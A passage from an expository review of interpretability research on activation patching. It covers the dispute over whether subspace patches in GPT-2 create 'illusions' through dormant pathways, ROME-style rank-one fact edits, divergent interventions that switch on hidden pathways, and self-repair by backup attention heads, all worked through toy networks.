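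The example is mathematically correct but unlike a typical prompt in this experiment. At the average logit difference of 3.3, the model favours the right name by about 27 to 1. A 46.7% drop reduces that to about 6 to 1, a considerable loss of confidence even though the answer stays the same. But the reported figure is an average of ratios, so prompts whose logit difference was originally near zero could have influenced it disproportionately.

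Makelov and colleagues' main defence is that several components contribute to the answer. Four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so patching one component may not change the answer even if that component matters. Three components that each removed 46.7% of the logit difference would together change the answer reliably.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this defence. When they trained a direction separately in each attention head of layer 8, accuracy was 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, which belong to the known circuit. Accuracy for those two heads together stayed below 20%. Low accuracy for one component therefore does not show that the component is unimportant.

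Whether the MLP direction would have misled a researcher depends on the measure they used. A researcher who required the answer to change would have rejected the direction immediately, but one who ranked components by their effect on the logit difference could have added MLP layer 8 to the circuit by mistake.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the nullspace/rowspace test, showing that it can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. This criticism is more about what should count as an illusion than about how well these experiments worked.

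### Changing a recalled fact

In the factual recall experiments, patching changed the model's answers as well as its scores. Makelov and colleagues took facts from CounterFact, a dataset for research on editing facts, that GPT2-XL recalled correctly, and formed 40 pairs across eight relations. In a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they patched from the last token of one landmark's name to the last token of the other's. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to raise the score of the other fact's answer, and repeated this across the model's layers.

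Patching along these directions very often made the model give the other answer. Patching the row-space part alone removed the effect, and patching the whole hidden activation had a negligible effect on the scores. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between the two landmarks' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the trained direction and about 0.4 with the row-space part. Most of that difference therefore lay in the down-projection's null space, where it could not affect the down-projection's output.

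Wu and colleagues reject the design of this experiment because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such training also tests only a trivial hypothesis, that the patched model should return the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could satisfy this hypothesis and that none would work on facts outside its own pair. They argue that DAS, like any other method with learned parameters, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

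Makelov and colleagues wanted to know whether a patch could change a recalled fact through a layer where patching the whole activation made almost no difference. This is a narrower aim than finding a general direction for facts, and one pair is enough to show that a patch can do it. They also partly accept the criticism. The conference version of their paper says that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. Its authors include Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply.

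Tanyel and Ayvaz's result for a single pair may explain why success was so easy. It implies that a direction with a sizeable effect exists wherever the change in activation and the gradient are both large. Success on one pair is therefore very weak evidence of what a layer does. This supports both the objection to the training design and the warning that a successful patch cannot locate a fact. The experiment does not show how often a direction that works on many unseen facts would depend on a dormant pathway.

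### From patches to weight edits

Training on a single fact is normal in model editing, where the goal is to change one thing that a model recalls. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes it, ROME first uses causal tracing, a form of patching, to find the layers essential for retrieving facts. It then changes the down-projection of an MLP layer in the middle of the network:

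W₂′ = W₂ + a bᵀ

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it can change the layer's output only along the single vector a. The vector b determines how strongly each hidden activation triggers the change. Let k be a hidden activation that represents the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and let t be an output that would make the model give the new answer. The edited layer must turn k into t, which requires

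a = t − W₂k and b·k = 1

Many vectors b satisfy the second condition. ROME chooses the one that least changes the outputs for other inputs, b = Σ⁻¹k / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k), where the matrix Σ describes how hidden activations vary across ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues proved that this choice minimises the total variance of the extra output if the activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.

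An edit and a patch change the layer's output in similar ways. On a hidden activation x, the edit adds (b·x)a. A patch from h_A into h_B along v adds (v·h_A − v·h_B)W₂v. Both take one number from the hidden activation and multiply a fixed output vector by it. For any such patch, a rank-one edit that has exactly the same effect on the layer's output at that token is

a = (v·h_A − v·h_B)W₂v, with any b for which b·h_B = 1

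In the three-unit network, for example, the output weights were (0, 2, 1), and patching from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 added 4 to the output. Since h_B was (1, 0, 1), the vector b = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition. The edit then changes the output weights to (4, 2, 1), and the network returns 5 for an input of 1. The first unit, which had no effect on the output before the edit, now affects it.

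An edit, unlike a patch, is permanent and acts at every token, so the two could still affect the model's answer differently. Makelov and colleagues compared them on their pairs of facts and found negligible differences.

Going from an edit to a patch works only approximately. The direction in a patch has length 1, which limits how much it can add to the output, and this limit mattered in practice. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a related intervention that replaces x with x − (v·x)v and lets v have any length. The best match to a given edit has the form

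v = αW₂⁺a + u

where α is a positive number, W₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse from the earlier derivation, and u lies in the null space of W₂. The first term makes the layer write along a. The second writes nothing, but training can adjust it so that v·x varies with the input in the way that the edit requires.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, this intervention closely matched ROME on every measure that Makelov and colleagues used, including the rewrite score, which is 0 when the probability of the new answer does not change and 1 when the model becomes certain of it. When they removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, so the intervention depended almost entirely on differences between inputs that the unedited layer ignores.

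### Why edits work where facts do not seem to be stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits to a fact also succeed in layers that do not seem to store it, although ROME's two steps suggest that an edit should work best in the layer where causal tracing locates the fact.

Makelov and colleagues explain this by noting that edits and patches are nearly equivalent. Even an MLP layer that plays no part in recalling a fact can hold information about the subject and write along a direction that later components read. An edit can make the layer write along that direction in response to the subject, so the fact need not have been stored in the layer beforehand.

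For any nonzero k and any t, algebra alone guarantees that some rank-one edit makes the layer turn k into t, whatever the layer normally does. It is less obvious how the edit can respond to one subject without disturbing most other inputs, and the information in the null space helps explain this.

Makelov and colleagues do not call such an edit spurious, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact. They acknowledge that they judged edits only by the rewrite score and the overall change to the model, and did not check whether other facts that depend on the edited one also changed.

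Later research has found that editing methods with high success rates can still make fragile changes. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that ROME and three related methods succeeded on more than 99% of edits. ROME's success rate then dropped by 39% when the test rephrased the subject, by 87% when it shuffled the order of the subject's words, and by 10.2% when it added a long random context.

The formula for the edit suggests a reason. The edit adds (b·x)a, and b·x equals 1 only for the activation k that the researcher used. If another wording produces a different activation, the edit may have too little effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) supports this explanation. In layers 5 to 25, the activations for original and rephrased prompts grew less alike with depth. ROME's success on rephrased prompts fell similarly but stayed high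 on the original prompts. The paper proposes that the divergence partly causes the failures.

Newer work also supports the distinction between locating and editing facts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) takes it as established that the layer where a fact appears to be need not be the best one to edit. Its experiments used ROME on Llama-3.1-8B to measure the mismatch between the changes that a fact requires in English and in another language. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts left most of this mismatch, reducing it from 0.864 to 0.774 for German and from 0.895 to 0.801 for Hindi.

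According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), many edits produce the desired output without the model necessarily absorbing the new knowledge, and researchers still lack a systematic understanding of where facts are stored. These findings fit the dormant-pathway explanation but do not test it directly, because an edit to a layer that does store the fact could also be fragile.

### Later patching experiments

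Makelov and colleagues recommended searching for directions in the residual stream instead of inside MLP layers, and checking results by more than their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), one of the papers that followed this advice, patches the residual stream. Its method also never trains the subspaces for their effect on the output, but divides the activation into parts that depend on one another as little as possible. The misleading mixture would leave strongly dependent parts, so the method should avoid it.

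Later work on larger models has weakened the case that the residual stream is a safe place to search. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions there in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Inside the network, these directions had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most of the places tested. Some also changed the output where whole-state patching had no significant effect, mostly by altering where later attention heads attend.

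Liu and Chen included the name task in a search for dormant pathways in unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units operating outside their normal range. This is compatible with the original MLP result because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream and counted an intervention as successful only if it changed the answer, which the learned direction in MLP layer 8 rarely did.

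## Whether a dormant-pathway effect is an illusion

Wu and colleagues accept that a patch can change the output through a direction that barely varies on real inputs, but object to calling this an illusion. They think such effects are facts about distributed representations, which are spread across many units, and that a good interpretability method should find them. Makelov and colleagues use "illusion" to mean the impression that part of a network carries a concept when it plays no such role on real inputs. They had already acknowledged that the label was a judgment call when they first described the effect in a 2023 blog post, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*.

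### The third unit under the nullspace/rowspace test

Wu and colleagues return to the three-unit network, whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output weights are (0, 2, 1). They apply the nullspace/rowspace test to the third unit, which both sides regard as faithful. The row space contains only multiples of (0, 2, 1), and the null space is the plane at right angles to it. The third unit has a part in each:

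(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part lies in the null space, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The second lies in the row space. Now patch from the run on 5 into the run on 1. The hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), so along the row-space part they differ by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the patch gives

(1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (1, 0.32, 1.16)

output = 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8

Patching the third unit raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching only its row-space part raises it by 0.8, or 20% as much. The remaining 80% arises because the full patch turns a difference along the null-space part into a shift along the row-space part. Makelov and colleagues treat this conversion as the mark of an illusion, so their test would seem to reject the direction they consider faithful.

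However, the figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the row-space part, which is about 0.45. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the row-space part spans, which amounts to rescaling that part to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling in a footnote and expect it to make the third unit look even worse. In fact it removes the problem:

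(1, 0, 1) + (4/√5) × (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

output = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

The third unit therefore passes the test in the form Makelov and colleagues used, but so does the direction they call illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The row space has only one dimension, so rescaling gives the same vector, up to sign, for every direction that can affect the output.

| Direction | Output after patching the direction | Output after patching its row-space part, not rescaled | Output after patching its row-space part, rescaled |
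|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| "Illusory" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Direction of real variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the "illusory" direction does better on the test than the faithful one, and with rescaling all three directions pass, so neither version can separate faithful directions from misleading ones in this network. The test is more informative in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, where the row space has 768 dimensions and the genuine signal bypasses the layer through the residual stream. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a faithful direction would have failed the test in the GPT-2 experiments.

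### Natural variation in the null space

Wu and colleagues make the broader point that a faithful description of how a network represents something may include variation that later layers ignore. The last row of the table supports this. Real inputs to the three-unit network produce only hidden states that are multiples of (1, 0, 1), so patching along that direction replaces the whole hidden state, and the result is not misleading. Yet 90% of the direction's squared length lies in the null space of the output weights.

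This is a good objection to rejecting a direction merely because much of it lies in the null space. Makelov and colleagues do cite reliance on a large disconnected component as one reason for suspicion, but their test measures something more specific. Suppose that two activations differ by exactly c·v, where c is a number and v = v_null + v_row. Patching along the rescaled row-space part then adds c·v_row to the activation. Since W₂v_null = 0,

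W₂(c·v_row) = W₂(c·v)

and the patch has its full effect, however long v_null is. The effect shrinks only if the activations differ less along v_row, relative to its length, than they do along v_null. The rescaled test is therefore sensitive to a mismatch between the two parts, which is what the explanation in terms of dormant directions predicts.

Wu and colleagues also argue that patching "by construction" yields only activations that inputs can produce. This is true when the whole state is patched at a single place, but subspace patching produced states that no input can produce, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5), in the three-unit network.

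### Two ways to copy the input

Wu and colleagues give a second reason for treating the "illusory" direction as real. They describe the hidden state using the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) instead of the three original units. The values along these directions are x/√2, −x/√2 and x, and their output weights are √2, √2 and 1. The network then computes

output = √2 × (x/√2) + √2 × (−x/√2) + x = x − x + x

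Replacing the first term with x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′. Replacing the last gives x − x + x′ = x′. So there are two ways to describe how the network copies its input, and a patch to either copy succeeds. Their framework, causal abstraction, uses the results of such patches to evaluate a proposed algorithm, so it can't determine which of two equally successful matches is the real one. Matching more of the hidden values could narrow the choice, but they expect complex networks to have several fully correct descriptions even then.

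Makelov and colleagues themselves give a rotation that makes the ambiguity even clearer. It uses these three directions:

| Direction | Value on input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 | Carries the input |
| d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 | Disconnected |
| d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 | Dormant |

The "illusory" direction is now the only one that carries the input to the output. The original third unit has no component along it:

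(0, 0, 1) = −(2/√6)d₂ + (1/√3)d₃

In these coordinates, the third unit is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, just as (1, 1, 0)/√2 was in the original coordinates. If either direction is treated as genuine, the other looks like an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept this and describe the distinction in the three-unit network as artificial, made only for explanation. Their case for calling the effect an illusion therefore has to depend on a property that real transformers have and this network lacks.

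### Boundaries between components

Makelov and colleagues assume that explanations should not cross the boundaries between a transformer's components. In the name task, the position signal that the S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream corresponds to the third unit. The disconnected and dormant directions lie in the hidden activation of MLP layer 8. A rotation that made the sum of these directions look faithful would have to mix that activation with the output of attention heads.

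*An interpretability illusion for activation patching* considers what would happen if a researcher treated the S-inhibition heads and MLP layer 8 as one component. Suppose the heads write −1 along the position direction on one prompt and +1 on the other, while the MLP layer writes nothing. If a patch made the MLP layer write +2 on the first prompt, the combined output would be −1 + 2 = +1, a value that real inputs produce. The component's output would then stay on-manifold, which would remove one of the main reasons to distrust the patch.

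The argument for keeping the components separate is partly empirical. According to Makelov and colleagues, earlier research found that tasks that involve manipulating text in the prompt rely mainly on attention heads, while MLP layers help recall facts and common word pairs. Combining the two would probably make explanations more complicated. It would also treat a signal and a later function of that signal as parts of one state, because MLP layer 8 receives a residual stream that already contains the heads' output.

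Even so, a component is not always the right unit of explanation. When Wu and colleagues looked for the correct name in the attention heads of layer 9, they had no success with the strongest name mover head alone and needed up to 11 heads to get close to the best accuracy. An explanation of how that layer handles names would have to span several heads. Researchers therefore need evidence for the boundaries they choose, but this result doesn't justify merging heads with an MLP layer, since the heads of one layer work in parallel.

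### The cancellation reading

MLP layer 8 might also contain two real subspaces that carry the position signal but normally cancel each other out. Patching the whole layer would change both and leave the output unchanged, while patching only one would stop them from cancelling and change the output. Makelov and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They see no general reason to trust experiments on whole components over experiments on subspaces, and earlier work had found attention heads that partly counteract others.

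They consider it less likely for three reasons. First, the random-weight experiment shows that such directions also exist in layers that have learned nothing. Second, it would be surprising if features with strong individual effects often cancelled almost exactly. Third, their account predicts such a direction in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and it is unlikely that all those layers take part in the task.

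The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the cancellation requires no coincidence. Let a be the activation's value along v_dis, which varies, and let c be its value along v_dor, which stays constant. The values along the sum and difference of the two directions are

along (v_dis + v_dor)/√2: (a + c)/√2

along (v_dis − v_dor)/√2: (a − c)/√2

Since W₂v_dis = 0, these two parts contribute (a + c)/2 and −(a − c)/2 times W₂v_dor to the layer's output. The contributions sum to c·W₂v_dor, so a cancels whatever its value. Any disconnected direction and any dormant direction at right angles to it can therefore be redescribed as two cancelling directions. The improbability of exact cancellation is evidence only against the stronger claim that training produced two separate features that happen to balance.

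The random-weight result also counts against that stronger claim, because training didn't produce the balance in the random layer. An experiment in *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* gives further evidence against it. When DAS could change only some of the neurons in MLP layer 8, its effect grew in proportion to the number of neurons it could change. This is better explained as a general consequence of the layer's size than by a pair of features stored in a few neurons, although it doesn't rule out features spread across the whole layer.

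The same algebra would describe two heads that write equal and opposite signals, but *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* treats that case as a more serious candidate for real cancellation because the signals come from different components. The difference in judgment therefore depends entirely on how the network is divided into components.

There would be better evidence that two directions inside one layer have separate roles if their contributions stopped cancelling on some real inputs. In the equations above, the contributions stop cancelling only if c varies, and then v_dor is not dormant on those inputs.

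### The conference version

Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply that rejects the word "illusion" and the version of the original paper that appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the word still in its title. In the longer preprint, Makelov, Lange and Nanda thank Geiger for pushback on its framing, and Wu and colleagues thank the three of them for feedback on a draft of the reply.

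Makelov and colleagues state the problem more narrowly in places in the conference version. In its abstract, they attribute illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions". They contrast creating a variable with robustly finding one that the model uses in a wide range of contexts, whereas in the preprint they contrast it with finding one that the model uses. They also hypothesize that patching some directions in the MLP layers of trained transformers will strongly shift the output towards the other prompt's answer, and that this effect will be much weaker without the directions' null-space part. Others can test this hypothesis without settling what "illusion" means.

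The conference version does not discuss cancelling subspaces or defend component boundaries, but it refers readers to the preprint as the full version. It also concedes that anyone who allows patches along arbitrary directions must treat the rotated toy network as identical to the original. Geiger's authorship of both papers is therefore compatible with agreement about the mathematics and continuing disagreement about whether to call the effect an illusion.

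### What a network can do and what it does

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different standards for a faithful explanation. Wu and colleagues hold that a hypothesis with 100% interchange intervention accuracy faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the researcher's interventions. By this standard, the "illusory" direction in the three-unit network and the third unit both qualify. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe the computation the model actually performs, although they admit that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define.

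These standards differ because a patch along v keeps everything at right angles to v fixed. On real inputs to the three-unit network, any change in the value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 comes with an equal and opposite change along (−1, 1, 0)/√2. A patch changes one without the other. Its effect is a real consequence of the network's weights, but it occurs in a state that no input produces.

Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure", a fair description of a direction that can affect the answer but normally doesn't. Their position is strongest for claims about what the network can do.

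The ambiguity of the three-unit network is a weaker defence of the claim that MLP layer 8 sends the name movers information about which name came first in ordinary runs. Patching the whole layer did not move the answer towards the other name, and the layer's output along the position direction hardly depended on name order until the patch changed it. Neither result depends on how a researcher rotates the hidden activation, though both require the layer to be a meaningful unit. If it is, the ambiguity is no defence of the claim. The patch has a real effect, but it is a mistake to infer from it that the layer normally carries the signal.

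Because dormancy depends on the inputs, that conclusion applies only to the kind of text the experiments used. Even if the model normally used the same direction on other text, the patch would still be misleading evidence about how the model chooses names.

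## How unnatural states switch on unused pathways

A patch can create an unnatural state even if nobody trained a direction for its effect, because it can combine parts of two natural states, and those parts may never occur together on a real input. Grant and colleagues show how generally this happens and build small circuits in which it leads to false conclusions. Their main circuit contains nonlinear units, which an unnatural state can switch on.

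### Mixing two natural states

Suppose that the activation at some place has two numbers and that the natural distribution fills a disc. Real inputs produce every state within a distance r of the origin and none beyond it. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Copying the first number of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the origin is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The patched state lies outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has a value that occurs on real inputs. But if both original states lie within r/√2 of the origin, any mixture of their coordinates stays inside the disc.

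Grant and colleagues also prove that the sets of natural states that never have this problem are the Cartesian products, in which every value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. Suppose patching never produces a state outside the natural set. We can then build any point t = (t₁, …, t_d) whose coordinates each occur in some natural state. We start from a natural state that has t₁ as its first coordinate, copy in t₂ from a natural state that has it, then t₃, and so on. Each patch gives another natural state, so the set contains t and therefore every such combination.

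If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Some non-convex sets also qualify, such as the four points (±1, ±1). A square with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) fails because a patch can combine (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), which is outside the square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees fixes this, and DAS could in principle learn such a rotation, but no rotation makes a disc qualify.

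The theorem addresses whether a patched state can occur on a real input, but not how often it does. If two coordinates are strongly correlated, a patch may produce a combination of values that is possible but extremely rare, and the network's response may be weak evidence about ordinary runs.

### How far interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds a vector equal to the mean activation under one condition minus the mean under another. They used it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to repeat an earlier experiment on how a model links entities to attributes, with 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer. For the second, they replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For the third, they used Boundless DAS,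 a version of DAS that learns the subspace's size as well as its orientation, to collect 1,000 patched states from a price-judging task.

Grant and colleagues compared intervened and natural states using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points has to move to coincide with the other. Even two samples of natural states differ somewhat, so they needed a baseline. For each intervened state, they took the natural state that the intervention was meant to imitate. They measured how far these natural states lay from the original natural sample and subtracted that distance. Under all three methods, the intervened states were further from the natural sample than this baseline, even where the intervention produced the intended behaviour with high accuracy.

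The autoencoder result applies to experiments that replace the whole activation with its reconstruction. The edit described earlier, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it avoids this source of divergence, but it may still produce an unnatural state.

These measurements show that divergence is common, but not how often it changes a conclusion. The distance covers every dimension of the activation, including any that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues therefore do not claim that the studies they repeated were wrong.

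### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Under one formal definition, an intervention meant to produce a state of class K is divergent if no real input of class K produces that state. An intervention can therefore be divergent even if real inputs of another class produce the same state.

Divergence is harmless if the later computation ignores it. Write ψ for that computation and v for the part of the intervened state that departs from the natural distribution. The simplest harmless case is

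ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every natural state h

This holds if v lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. It also holds if v only makes an already negative input to a ReLU unit more negative, since a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input.

In slides on the work, Grant and colleagues use a small matrix to show that even this kind of change is harmless only for some claims. The matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), and v is (1, 1). Multiplying the rows by v gives 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0, so adding v leaves the layer's output unchanged, and a claim about that output is safe. But the separate products, such as 1 and −1, are not zero, so a claim about how the layer arrives at its output could still be wrong.

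Divergence can also be harmless in a direction the network does use. Suppose later layers depend only on the sign of the second number in a state, and real inputs produce (1, 1) and (3, 3). Copying the second number of (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which no input produces. The sign is still positive, so the output does not change. Grant and colleagues consider such a patch compatible with the claim that this number carries the variable, because the patched state stays on the correct side of the network's decision boundary.

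Pernicious divergence activates a dormant pathway, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, or sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. The harm again depends on the claim. A patch that works through a dormant pathway supports the claim that the network contains a pathway that does X, but not that the researcher has found the one the network normally uses to do X.

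For claims about the natural mechanism, Liu and Chen call an intervention pernicious if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, uses the terms more loosely. It labels an off-manifold patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in score and pernicious otherwise. By that rule, a patch that slightly overshoots the natural range and works entirely through the natural mechanism would count as pernicious if its effect were 10% or more.

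Makelov and colleagues' mixtures of disconnected and dormant directions are pernicious in Liu and Chen's sense. Grant and colleagues add an example that looks different but has the same structure. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and on real inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only the second number of the latter state into the former gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The patch reproduces the other run's output exactly, although h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing in either run.

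Grant and colleagues think such balanced units are unlikely in practice, because two rows of a weight matrix would have to be proportional, or the inputs would have to vary in so few dimensions that the rows behaved as if they were. This is reasonable for individual units. The second unit is an equal mixture, up to sign, of a disconnected direction, (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, and a dormant one, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. But an ordinary MLP layer can contain such mixtures without any pair of balanced units.

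### A unit that only the intervention activates

The nonlinear example takes a state with four numbers and passes it through three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Real inputs produce two states of each class. The class-A states have mean (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the class-B states have mean (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference vector is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Grant and colleagues add δ to each class-B state.

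| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A₁ and A₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both class-B states become class A, so the intervention succeeds every time. But B₁ changes class only because of unit 3, which no natural state activates. The patch activates it by lowering the fourth number, which is always 0 or 1 on real inputs, to −0.5. If the fourth number had been 0, unit 3 would have stayed inactive. B₁'s resulting score of 0.5 is the same as A₂'s, so the problem can't be detected from the output. Changing the strength of the push would not help, because as δ grows from zero,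 unit 3 becomes active before unit 1 or unit 2.

B₂ crosses over through unit 1, which A₁ also activates to 0.25. The patched state is still unnatural, but it produces the answer through a unit that the network uses for class A. A claim about which numbers activate that unit could still be wrong, because in A₁ the first number alone supplies the 0.75 that lifts unit 1 above its threshold, while in B₂ + δ the total comes from the first, second and fourth numbers. The same vector can therefore be pernicious on one input and harmless on another, at least for a claim about units.

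Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by projecting the patched state onto the convex hull of the natural class-A states, which means moving it to the nearest weighted average of those states. The effect on B₁ then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused it.

The table shows that when an effect disappears under projection, this is not evidence that a dormant pathway produced it. The convex hull is the line between A₁ and A₂, two natural class-A states. The point on it nearest to B₁ + δ is the midpoint, which scores 0, so the network does not classify it as class A even though both ends of the line are class A. B₂ + δ projects to the same midpoint and also loses its effect, although that effect came through a natural unit.

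The midpoint is an unlucky place to land. Every point on the line has the form (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), and its score is

0.5t − 0.25 if t ≥ 0.5, and 0.5 − t if t ≤ 0.5

which is zero only at t = 0.5. But mean-difference patching aims at precisely this point, because adding δ to the mean of class B gives the mean of class A. Projection onto a convex hull guarantees only that the result is an average of natural states. No real input has to produce such an average, and the network need not treat it like the states that went into it.

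### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A divergent state can also produce correct behaviour in every test and different behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, formally defined as a change to the activation that does not affect behaviour in one set of contexts but does in a larger set.

They illustrate it by extending the ReLU circuit with a third class, C, and a context variable c that comes from elsewhere in the network. The new scores are

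A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network predicts the class with the highest score, and A wins a tie with either of the others. For B₁ + δ, unit 3 equals 0.5 and the other units equal 0, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore predicts A if c is at most 0.75, and C if c is larger.

The natural state A₁ also gives A and B a score of 0.25, but its score for C is c − 1, so the network predicts C only if c exceeds 1.25. The threshold is also 1.25 for both class-B states, and it is 1.5 for A₂. Grant and colleagues give the natural threshold as 1, which is where the score for C becomes positive, but that score must exceed 0.25 before the network predicts C. So when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the network predicts C after the intervention on B₁ but not for any natural state.

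After the intervention on B₁, unit 3 brings C half a point closer to winning. A researcher who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would miss this, because the intervention would succeed every time, and might conclude that it had turned B₁ into an ordinary class-A state. The intervention on B₂ does not have this hidden effect, because it produces the same values in the three units as A₁, so its threshold is also 1.25.

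Testing more contexts can reveal such changes, but nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing for sensitivity to context and reporting any divergence outside the null space. They also propose a training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. They acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

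### When backup components hide real use

Components that respond to an unnatural state can also make a component that the network uses seem unimportant. When a researcher ablates the used component, others may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied self-repair by ablating parts of a language model during factual recall. It warned that ranking components by the total effect of ablating them does not fully reflect how the intact network works. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads on the full range of pretraining text. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of different models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads.

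In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small. The average logit difference on the name task fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact network, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Measurements on the intact network can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when ablated. They differ only after the researcher removes whatever the backup replaces. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew once the name movers were removed. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance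 and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact network scored 0.67. In eight other models, they added the heads selected by this method to incomplete circuits for repeated text. These heads worked better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-ranked heads of the relevant type in only five.

It is less clear that backups are really dormant, since those in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups respond to other components all the time. They studied true/false judgements in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement of the opposite class,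 and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later direction was roughly

contribution = baseline + γλ

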